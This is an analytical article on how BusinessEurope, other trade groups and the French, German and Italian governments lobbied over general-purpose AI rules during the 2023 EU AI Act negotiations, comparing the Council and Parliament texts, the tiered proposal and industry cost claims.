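# BusinessEurope and industry lobbying on general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

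## The negotiations and the rules in dispute

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on a text. They reached a deal in December 2023. In the autumn before the deal, a dispute over general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) put the whole law in doubt. These models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Parliament wanted to impose legal duties on the companies that develop them. Business groups in Brussels mostly wanted the law to concentrate on particular uses of AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for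 the models, with no sanctions at first.

### A law built on intended use

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law. It took a risk-based approach, sorting AI systems by what people use them for and placing stricter duties on riskier ones. It proposed to ban a few practices, set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, require disclosure for chatbots and some other systems, and place almost no duties on the rest.

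A system's legal category depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider intends and describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company or other body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications can therefore determine the software's category from the use described in its own sales material.

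A firm that sells a language model cannot name a single intended purpose for it, because customers may use the same model to draft emails, rank job applicants or summarise patients' notes. If the law treats the model as having no intended purpose, the model has no risk category and its developer has no obligations, even though every product built on the model inherits its faults. If the law instead treats every possible use as intended, the model must meet all the high-risk requirements, even though its customers may mostly be writing advertising copy. Neither option is attractive, and the 2023 debate was largely about finding a rule between them.

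The 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The Council of the European Union, whose Presidency passes to a different member state every six months, started to add some. Under Slovenia's Presidency, it took the narrow view in a compromise text of November 2021 that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the Act, so duties would arise only once somebody put such a system to a regulated use. France held the Presidency next and reversed this, proposing certain duties for systems that could end up in high-risk products. The Czech Presidency then produced the version that became the Council's negotiating position.

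### The two mandates

The ministers adopted that position unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their ambassadors had already approved the text on 18 November. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), document 14954/22, sets out the rules mainly in Article 4b. They apply to general-purpose AI systems, which the text defines by functions such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. Although the text refers to "systems", the rules also cover a pre-trained model that the customer still has to fine-tune.

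Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements would apply only once the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation over which the member states keep a say. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt these acts. Once they applied, the provider would have to check its own conformity, keep the technical documentation available for ten years, monitor the system after release and give other providers the information they needed to comply.

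Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The provider had to exclude them in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. It is hard to judge how useful this exemption was. The developer of a little-known translation model could probably have relied on it, but the developer of a model with millions of users would have had trouble claiming that it expected no misuse.

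Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by which time ChatGPT had been public for half a year. Its members wrote of "foundation models". According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of the June 2023 amendments, developers design these models for generality and versatility of output, often train them on broad data, and see them put to tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's briefing, notes that such models would not count as high-risk by default. They had their own provision, Article 28b. Before putting a foundation model on the market, its developer had to:

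- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included checking the sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
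- reduce the use of energy and resources, and make their consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream providers (companies that build their own AI systems on the model) meet their duties;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

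Article 28b applied whether the developer sold the model, released it under an open-source licence or offered it as an online service. It had no exception for developers who ruled out high-risk uses and no lighter version for small models. The law set out the duties, so developers would not have had to wait for the Commission to define them. But many of its terms, especially "appropriate", left much of the detail to technical standards. A developer that followed the official European standards would have been presumed to comply.

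### One CV tool under both texts

Suppose a start-up pays for online access to another company's language model, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and sells the tool to employers.

The start-up's own obligations are much the same under both mandates. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the start-up, as the provider of a high-risk system, must meet all the requirements, from risk management to conformity assessment. Both texts exempt trivial cases. The Council's excludes systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's covers only those that pose a significant risk. A tool that decides whose application gets read first would be unlikely to qualify for either exemption. The employer also has duties, and Parliament added a requirement to assess the effect on fundamental rights before the tool goes into use.

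The two texts differ a great deal for the developer of the language model. Under the Council's version, the developer has no obligations under Article 4b until the Commission has adopted its implementing acts. After that, its obligations depend on its terms of use. If it permits hiring tools, it must meet the adapted high-risk requirements and help the start-up comply. If it has validly excluded every high-risk use, Article 4b does not apply and the start-up is violating the instructions. Once the developer learns of the misuse, it must take proportionate measures against it, which could well mean ending the start-up's access to the model.

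Under Parliament's version, the developer would do most of its compliance work before the start-up signs up, and would do the same work for a customer with a low-risk use, such as writing greeting cards. Because it sells access to the model online, it would also have to cooperate with the start-up for as long as the service runs, unless it hands over the model and enough information for the start-up to comply without further help. Parliament's version also covers the contract between them. If a stronger party imposes unfair terms on a small firm for components of a high-risk system, those terms would not bind the small firm.

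If the model tends to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names, both texts make the start-up responsible for finding this out. Only Parliament's text would have required the developer to examine its training data for bias from the first day, regardless of its terms of use.

### The trilogues and the October tiers

Parliament and Council usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. A few members of Parliament negotiate with the Council Presidency, which Spain held in the second half of 2023. The Presidency needs a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee, and has to go back to them when it wants to concede more. Between the political meetings, officials prepare compromise wording. Both institutions vote in public on the finished text, but by then little of it is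 open to change.

The first trilogue on the AI Act was on 14 June 2023, directly after Parliament's vote. The next two, in July and early October, dealt mostly with easier matters. Foundation models came up for political guidance at the fourth, on 24 October. A week earlier, the Presidency had sent the ambassadors a paper on possible compromises, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), document 13921/23. The paper outlined a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the top tier.

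| Tier | Which models or systems | What the provider would owe |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Document the model, its training and internal test results; evaluate it by standard methods; inform downstream providers and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Models beyond the current state of the art, which their developers may not fully understand | The same, plus regular outside red-teaming, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular compliance checks |
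| General-purpose AI systems "at scale" | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (both figures provisional) | Outside red-teaming and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Testers vetted by a new EU body, the AI Office, would red-team very capable models before release, and the developer would have to send the Office the results. Independent auditors would carry out the later checks, but the paper describes these as checks on the transparency duties, which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. Developers would also meet in a forum to draft a voluntary code of conduct on managing risk. As a last resort, the Office could suspend a model.

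Officials had no reliable way to measure which models were "very capable", as the paper acknowledges, so they used the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), instead. They did not set a figure for the threshold, but it was to match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the Office and could then argue that the model did not belong in the tier. The Office could also add a model below the threshold in exceptional cases.

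The Presidency was sharing ideas, which it called "landing zones", rather than draft law, and it asked the governments for early reactions. It marked the paper LIMITE, a label for documents that officials may not release to the public without permission.

That label matters a great deal for lobbyists, because the public could read only the two mandates, and by October the negotiators were already moving away from them. The ambassadors discussed the paper on 20 October, three days after its date, so a lobbyist who wanted a government to object to the user threshold had to know about it by then. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news item of 19 October, reports that the news service Contexte had the paper. On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, issued *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with the German developer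 Aleph Alpha and two other firms. It summarises all three tiers and rejects the compute threshold. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), also from October, uses the Presidency's own terms, "very capable foundation models" and systems "at scale". Google's staff may have picked these up from the press or from an official, so the shared vocabulary does not prove that they held the document, but it does show that they could respond to the compromise while the public had only the mandates.

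The secrecy also makes influence hard to trace. When a clause changes between two restricted drafts, there is usually no public record of who asked for it.

### The trade groups

Six business associations matter most in what follows.

- BusinessEurope is a confederation of about forty national employer and industry federations, among them Germany's BDI, France's Medef and Italy's Confindustria. Through them it speaks for companies of all sectors, most of which would buy or build on a GPAI model and never develop one.
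- DigitalEurope represents the digital industry. National technology associations belong to it, and so do large companies, both European (SAP, Siemens) and American (Microsoft, Google).
- CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.
- BSA, also known as The Software Alliance, is another American group. It represents makers of business software such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce.
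- DOT Europe speaks for internet companies active in Europe, including Google, Meta and Airbnb.
- The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) brings together some sixty chief executives and chairs of large European companies, who join in person and by invitation.

Google belongs to three of these groups and Microsoft to at least two, so six statements with the same message are not six independent opinions. BusinessEurope and the ERT have a different kind of influence, since a government may listen to its own manufacturers when it would discount an American platform.

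### After 24 October

The fourth trilogue went fairly well. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress, and Taylor Wessing thought an agreement on tiered rules was within reach, with the strictest duties falling mainly on leading developers from outside Europe. Parliament had given up its plan for one set of rules for every foundation model.

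The negotiators had agreed on less than that suggests. A Presidency note of 24 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), document 15688/23, reports that the two sides settled how to classify high-risk systems that evening, but only explored possible compromises on foundation models without agreeing on any. Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) adds that they still had no criteria for the top tier of models, now called "high impact", and that Parliament's side opposed charging companies a fee to fund the AI Office. Officials had six weeks to turn the tiers into legal articles before the next trilogue, due on 6 December, and the Presidency needed a new mandate from the member states before it could offer those articles to Parliament.

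## What BusinessEurope and other trade groups asked for

BusinessEurope published its position on general-purpose AI, *The AI Act’s Final Stretch: Regulating AI Cannot be Rushed*, on 29 November 2023, a week before the trilogue at which the negotiators hoped to finish. The paper is less than two pages long.

### BusinessEurope's statement, point by point

The AI Act is based on the New Legislative Framework, the common EU rules under which makers of toys, lifts and machines check a finished product against legal requirements before they sell it. BusinessEurope wrote that "bolting" AI to that framework had caused several problems, and that the treatment of general-purpose and foundation models was one of the main ones. This diagnosis is fair, but the confederation's first recommendation was that the context of use should continue to determine the safety requirements, and it did not explain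 how such a law should deal with models that have no single intended purpose.

BusinessEurope was also worried about lawsuits. The EU was revising its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and the revision would cover AI systems. BusinessEurope called this disproportionately strict for consumer-facing businesses and expected the risk of litigation to be very noticeable for GPAI. The AI Act's negotiators could do little about that, since the directive was going through its own trilogue. The worry is also a reason to want duties on model developers, because a company facing a claim over a product built on someone else's model will need to know how the developer tested it.

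BusinessEurope wanted the negotiators to agree on definitions and scope before trying to agree on requirements. It pointed out that Parliament's text used "developers" in its recitals and that people in the debate spoke of "final", "upstream" and "downstream" providers, although the Act defined none of these roles. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small AI companies and start-ups, complained a day later that negotiators still hadn't agreed on what "models" and "systems" meant. Both were right that a company has to know its role before it can know its duties. With seven days left, though, asking to settle definitions first amounted to asking for more time.

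BusinessEurope wrote that the recent proposals had "emerged abruptly", without much consultation of governments, members of Parliament, industry or civil society. This was true of the tiers, which were six weeks old and had circulated in restricted papers. But the Council had discussed rules for general-purpose AI since 2021, and both mandates contained them. BusinessEurope also predicted, without evidence or examples, that most AI developers and users would be unable to comply. Most of them do not develop models, so the new duties would not have applied to them.

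BusinessEurope had a more technical objection to the term "systemic risk": it feared that adding another kind of risk would confuse everybody. The draft Act already referred to "risk" and "serious risk" in Article 3, "risk" in Article 65, "serious risk" in Article 67 and "significant risk" elsewhere. National authorities that police product safety take their notions of risk from another law, the Market Surveillance Regulation. Lawmakers can solve that problem by defining the new term properly. BusinessEurope did not discuss whether the most capable models might cause harm on a large scale.

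It did want the law to keep one duty, requiring each supplier in the value chain to give the next party the information that party needs to comply with the Act. Its members, mostly buyers of AI, would have received this information.

BusinessEurope did not endorse self-regulation, which France, Germany and Italy had proposed in a paper circulated eleven days earlier. It mentioned neither the paper nor codes of conduct. In a footnote, it added that Confindustria, its Italian member, "has not found a common position among its members" on the issues. It gave no reason, and the lack of a position does not mean that Confindustria was opposed. But the Italian government had backed a radical proposal while Italy's main employers' federation had no agreed position on BusinessEurope's much milder one.

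In February the confederation had signed a vaguer appeal to Parliament, which was still working out its position (BusinessEurope, *Joint industry statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, 23 February 2023). A copy published by the Bulgarian Industrial Association (BIA), *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, lists fourteen signatories, including carmakers, insurers, medical technology firms and BSA. The signatories asked for a risk-based law, a short list of high-risk uses, and freedom to divide responsibilities by contract. They did not mention general-purpose AI, although ChatGPT had been public for almost three months. By November BusinessEurope no longer mentioned contractual freedom and wanted a legal duty to pass on information, which is more useful to a firm that buys from a much larger supplier.

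### The other letters

Business leaders had made a stronger appeal in an open letter on 30 June, two weeks after Parliament's vote. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, reported that the signatories included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, and Meta's chief AI scientist. The president of Medef and three founders of the French model developer Mistral AI signed too. They warned that Parliament's version would drive companies and investors out of Europe. Yet the German text of the letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), contains concessions that later letters mostly lack. Among the essential matters to examine, the signatories included transparency about how developers build models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release. They opposed writing detailed rules into the Act. They wanted it to state general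 principles and leave the rest to an expert EU regulator, which would adapt the rules in dialogue with business.

The associations' objections changed as the negotiations progressed. On 29 September, when only the Council's and Parliament's negotiating mandates were available, CCIA Europe and fourteen other associations issued their *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). They asked lawmakers to focus on models "if used for high-risk applications" and to let developers forbid such uses, as the Council's text did. By the eve of the fourth trilogue, the objections were to the proposed tiers. DOT Europe's *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023) argued that the proposed criteria resembled those for very large platforms in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and did not capture the risk in a system's output.

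Three more appeals followed within five days in late November: DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a letter from the European Round Table for Industry (2023) to Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová, and BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023).

Table.Media reported on 17 November that BDI and Medef had written to the negotiators against two-tier regulation. *Joint letter from European industry players*, an undated text published by the Portuguese business confederation CIP, was also addressed to the negotiators. It criticised the tier for general-purpose AI "at scale", so its senders must have known of the October ideas. The two may be the same letter, but without better evidence it is safer to count them separately, because the CIP text does not identify its signatories and describes them only as "across the European region", which would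 be an odd description of two national federations.

| Date in 2023 | Signatories | Main demand on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Over 150 executives and other individuals | General principles in the Act, details left to an expert regulator |
| 29 September | CCIA Europe and 14 other associations | Cover models only when used for high-risk applications |
| 23 October | DOT Europe | No tiers |
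| 23 November | DigitalEurope and 32 other associations | Limit duties for foundation models to transparency |
| 24 November | ERT | No stricter rules for models, but compulsory sharing of information with downstream companies |
| 27 November | BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe, ITI, eco and Developers Alliance | No "high impact" class without a clear link to risk; a formal mechanism for sharing information |
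| 29 November | BusinessEurope | Safety requirements that depend on use; information for the next party |
| Undated, probably November | "European industry players" | Cover only systems deployed in high-risk applications; no outside testing regardless of risk |

The campaign was narrower than the table suggests, because BSA, CCIA and DOT Europe appear in it repeatedly and some groups used the same wording. Konfederacja Lewiatan, BusinessEurope's Polish member, sent its *Remarks of the Polish Confederation Lewiatan on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) to the digital ministry in Warsaw on 2 November. Lewiatan complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" and said that the proposals ignored the complexity of the value chain. BSA and its partners made both complaints in nearly identical sentences on 27 November. Lewiatan's assurance about its members' commitment to responsible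 AI also appears word for word in the September call and in DOT Europe's letter. In ZPP's *Joint Association Letter on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), eight associations credited CCIA Europe with their argument against size criteria. The ministry in Warsaw and the negotiators in Brussels thus received some of the same text, but it is unclear who drafted the shared passages.

### Where they disagreed

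All these groups wanted a law based on risk and use. They disagreed about what model developers should still have to do.

DigitalEurope supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. It did not name the states, but Mobile World Live interpreted this as support for the French, German and Italian proposal. Germany's digital association, Bitkom, signed the DigitalEurope letter. In a press release of the same day, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president explicitly backed the three governments' proposal for self-regulation and called the tiers a wrong turn.

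The ERT's chief executives run companies that will mostly use AI made elsewhere, and their requests reflect this. They opposed "stricter obligations" for models, but they also wanted developers "obliged" to share information on training data, data preparation, model parameters and evaluation tests. If "model parameters" meant the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, few commercial developers would have agreed. The ERT may only have meant basic facts such as a model's size. Either way, developers would have to run tests to share the results, so the demand implies more work for them than the letter's general opposition to stricter obligations suggests.

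The German AI Association, whose members included both model developers and their customers, sought a compromise. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on applications, and it distrusted the tiers, but it also wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of model developers. It argued that a small firm that gets no proper documentation of a model takes on liability it cannot manage. Such firms will either avoid the technology or buy from the biggest companies, which can afford to promise compensation if things go wrong. On this view, European developers could lose customers if the rules for developers were too light.

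BDI's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (19 September 2023) compares the three institutions' drafts and picks a preferred one for each article. Its entry for Parliament's article on foundation models is "preferred approach: none", which means that BDI found no draft acceptable, not that it wanted no rule. BDI accepted that the final law needed a suitable strategy for these systems. It favoured limited information duties, so that model providers could not monopolise the information others needed to comply. It also wanted the protection against unfair contract terms, which Parliament had reserved for small firms, to cover larger companies.

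Lewiatan objected to the asymmetry between the tiers. It wrote that appropriate safety requirements "should apply to all", because a small company can cause huge damage. This position is far from self-regulation, and it is in some tension with Lewiatan's other demand, that developers should not be responsible for what downstream users do.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which lobbies for small technology firms, wanted nearly the reverse. Its *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the December trilogue, asked for outside assessment of very large, dominant models and light rules for smaller developers. The group argued that the big providers would otherwise push the work of compliance onto their customers.

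### "Regulate uses, not technology"

The argument common to nearly all the letters is that risk comes from how people use a model. BDI, which put this most carefully, argued that a model's developer often cannot know its concrete uses, which may be unlimited in number, and so cannot reduce their risks even if it wants to. This is a convincing argument against making the developer answer for every application, because the developer lacks the knowledge that a hospital has of its patients or a recruiter has of its vacancies.

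It is a less convincing argument for leaving the model unregulated. The start-up that builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's model can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change. If they do, it can rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the output, perhaps fine-tune the model, or change supplier. But it cannot retrain the model or inspect the training data to find the cause. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the start-up has to test again. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance explained in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that small firms lack the money and technical resources to train such models and tend to access them through an online interface.

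The Mozilla Foundation, which supports an open internet, said that general-purpose models carry inherent risks to rights and safety, and pointed to a brief signed by more than 60 AI experts. Problems such as biased training data and weak security exist before anyone chooses a use for the model. One developer can check for them once, whereas a thousand customers would each have to check separately, with less information.

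BDI partly accepted this. It suggested limiting Parliament's risk duties to risks that are already known and concretely identifiable, but then asked for the main risk clause to be deleted. Parliament's text covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks. The difference matters because a developer that does not test its model will know of very few risks. The October joint letter from the French and German digital associations, Numeum and Bitkom (2023), went further and rejected any requirements on models as such, regardless of context. That position is hard to reconcile with the ERT's and BusinessEurope's demands for information, which are themselves requirements on model providers.

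### "High impact cannot be measured"

DigitalEurope wrote that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". BSA and its partners said that the criteria had no clear link to risk and that any measurement should rest on scientific consensus and consultation. Bitkom said that a model's size does not measure its risk, and Lewiatan feared a "glass ceiling" that would discourage European firms from growing.

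DigitalEurope's claim is wrong if taken literally, because officials can count training computation and users. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, defends computation as a practical indicator in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) because developers and regulators can apply it before anyone knows how a model will be used. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance proposed combining computing power with the numbers of business users and end users. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a compromise on 1 December under which heavier duties would start once a model showed significant impact in society (Stanford CRFM, 2023). This avoids guessing a model's impact from its size, but the duties would apply only after many people depend on the model.

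The industry's narrower complaint is stronger. According to The Future Society, the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs, a factor of 100,000. Such a wide range suggests that people disagreed about what they were measuring. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less computation. The Presidency's October paper had already partly addressed this by allowing exceptions in both directions.

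The undated letter proposed benchmark tests of performance as an alternative to computation, arguing that they come closest to a model's real risk. That may well be right, but regulators can sort models by test results only if somebody tests the models. The law would therefore have to require evaluations before regulators could use the results to decide who has further duties.

### The €300,000 bill

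Citing "the Commission's own data", DigitalEurope also wrote that under the law a firm with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI-enabled product on the market. Its footnote refers to page 153 of the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the Commission.

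The figure there is €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year, so "well over €300,000" overstates even the top of the range. It applies to a firm without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products). A firm of the same size that already has one would pay roughly €159,000 to €202,000.

The researchers based these estimates on the experience of one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching a medical device. They treated half of most costs as fixed and scaled the other half by the number of staff. Setting up a quality system would cost the 100-person company between €80,000 and €160,000, plus €62,400 a year for a full-time employee to oversee it. The researchers assumed audits by an outside body, although the Commission's proposal let the providers of most listed high-risk systems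 assess themselves. Other assumptions make the result too low, because the researchers priced labour at €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought unrealistic for AI specialists, and left out the sales a firm loses while it waits for approval.

CEPS had already objected to a similar use of its numbers. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that a small business would pay up to €400,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that only providers of high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed would be 10% of AI systems, need a quality management system, and that only firms without one bear the full cost. DigitalEurope left out both conditions when it used CEPS's numbers two years later.

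This was also not quite the Commission's own figure. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Commission staff as saying that their impact assessment left out the cost of quality systems because most companies making AI already have them. That is a generous assumption about young software firms, and DigitalEurope could fairly have challenged it.

The estimate covers the cost of the duties of a company that sells a high-risk system. It does not cover general-purpose models, and the researchers made it before any EU draft contained rules for them. Our CV start-up would face these costs whether or not the developer of its language model had duties. If the developer had none, the start-up might pay more, because it would have to find out for itself what the developer could have told it.

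The Future Society estimated that complying with Parliament's article would cost developers 0.07% to 1.34% of their investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOPs. For a model like GPT-4, with an investment of about €457 million, the cost would be roughly €1 million. These are rough calculations by an organisation with an interest in the result, and they leave out work that it assumed developers would do anyway. They also cover only the largest models, whereas Parliament's article applied to models of any size. Even at the low end, the estimated cost is more than €800,000, much of it for staff and paperwork that a smaller model would still require. DigitalEurope could have made a better argument than the one it used by pointing out that a European start-up that spent €5 million on a small model could have had to spend about a sixth of that again on compliance.

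## The French, German and Italian paper and the lobbying behind it

While the trade associations were writing letters, France, Germany and Italy turned against the tiered rules for general-purpose AI that the Spanish Presidency had proposed in October.

### The talks break down

On 9 November 2023, member state officials discussed foundation models in the Telecommunications Working Party, the Council committee that handles digital laws. Some objected to any plan to regulate these models. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* describes this as an unexpected setback, because the trilogues had been making progress. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, names the objectors as France, Germany and Italy and adds that they already wanted codes of conduct instead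 of legal duties.

Parliament and the Presidency were due to work on the same rules the next day, a Friday. Table.Media reported that Parliament's side left the room together because the Presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Tech Policy Press places the early exit at the 9 November meeting, but that was a meeting of a Council working party, where Parliament does not sit. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, was among those who left. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he recalled that on that Friday he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

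To pass the Act, the Council needed the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they could block any text with one more government on their side. But Parliament would not accept a law without rules for foundation models. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that the negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by taking the rules out of the Act and leaving them to a future AI body and implementing acts. He did not want that outcome, which would have been close to the Council's proposal of a year earlier.

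### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It was a "non-paper", an unofficial document with which governments can float a position without formally committing themselves. They began by welcoming the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted it to cover general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and their uses. For the models underneath, they proposed a procedure that would have worked roughly as follows:

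1. The developer of a foundation model publishes a model card, a technical data sheet with the model's capabilities, limits and intended uses and the results of any studies of bias.
2. A European AI governance body writes guidelines for the cards and checks how developers use them.
3. Developers follow codes of conduct based on the principles that the G7 countries had defined in their Hiroshima AI Process.
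4. If a developer seems to have broken its code, the authority makes the suspected violation public. It does not impose a fine.
5. Sanctions become possible only if developers break the codes systematically, and only after a "proper" analysis and impact assessment of what went wrong.

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) describes the last step, which makes the threshold for sanctions look very high. The authority could not have fined repeat offenders until someone had set up a system of sanctions, and in the EU an impact assessment usually comes before a new legislative proposal. The AI Act itself took more than two and a half years to go from proposal to deal.

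It is also unclear which companies the codes would have bound. The governments called their scheme "mandatory self-regulation", but *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, a Decoder article that draws on a Reuters report, describes voluntary rules that bind a company once it signs up. If that is right, a developer could have avoided the codes by not signing.

Model cards would have let the start-up with the CV-ranking tool compare the bias results of several models before choosing one. But if a card turned out to be wrong, the start-up could have expected little more than a public notice about the developer, and its own legal duties would have stayed the same.

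### The governments' reasons and the replies

The three governments repeated industry's argument that risk comes from the use of a model. They also opposed "un-tested norms", according to Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The October tiers were untested, but codes of conduct for foundation models were hardly better tested, and early evidence suggested that voluntary disclosure was poor. A Stanford study compared developers' practices with Parliament's draft and found that developers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data, computation and deployment. The study is cited in *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

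Industrial policy was probably the more important reason. France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral AI in Paris. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play "in the top AI league worldwide".

This argument doesn't explain why a government that wanted to help Mistral would object to extra duties for Mistral's largest competitors. The Future Society estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top tier, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Such a government may have expected Mistral to reach the top tier soon, or it may have objected to the lighter duties for everyone else. The governments themselves argued that if a code bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. That is plausible,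 but it implies that customers value binding rules, which makes it harder to argue that such rules would only be a burden on the companies that have to follow them.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted the premise and thought Europe's future was more likely to lie in "European applications built on top of American foundation models". In that case, lighter duties for foundation model developers would mainly help American companies.

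Parliament's reaction was hostile, and one of its officials told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war." In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an essay on Verfassungsblog, the researcher Jascha Bareis blamed the three governments for the deadlock and saw the large technology companies behind it. The Presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. On 21 November Table.Media wrote that the Council would probably not have a qualified majority for regulating foundation models by law.

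### Mistral AI

Mistral's founders, who had worked at Meta and Google, set up the company in the spring of 2023 and raised €105 million within about four weeks. It had about twenty employees. Most of what the public knows about its lobbying comes from campaign groups. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory published a second report, drawing on work by the French Observatoire des Multinationales and the German group LobbyControl. According to the report, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company started. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace.

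Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner shaped the French position on the AI Act. Polu's post is good evidence that Macron listened to start-ups, but it dates from June 2023, five months before the three-government paper, and the sentence the campaigners quote does not mention the Act.

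The most important link between Mistral and the French state was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He became a co-founding adviser to Mistral, a shareholder and its main lobbyist. He helped start the executives' open letter of June 2023, and he wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. In October he told the news site Sifted that the Act could kill the company. He also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Meta and Google. France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

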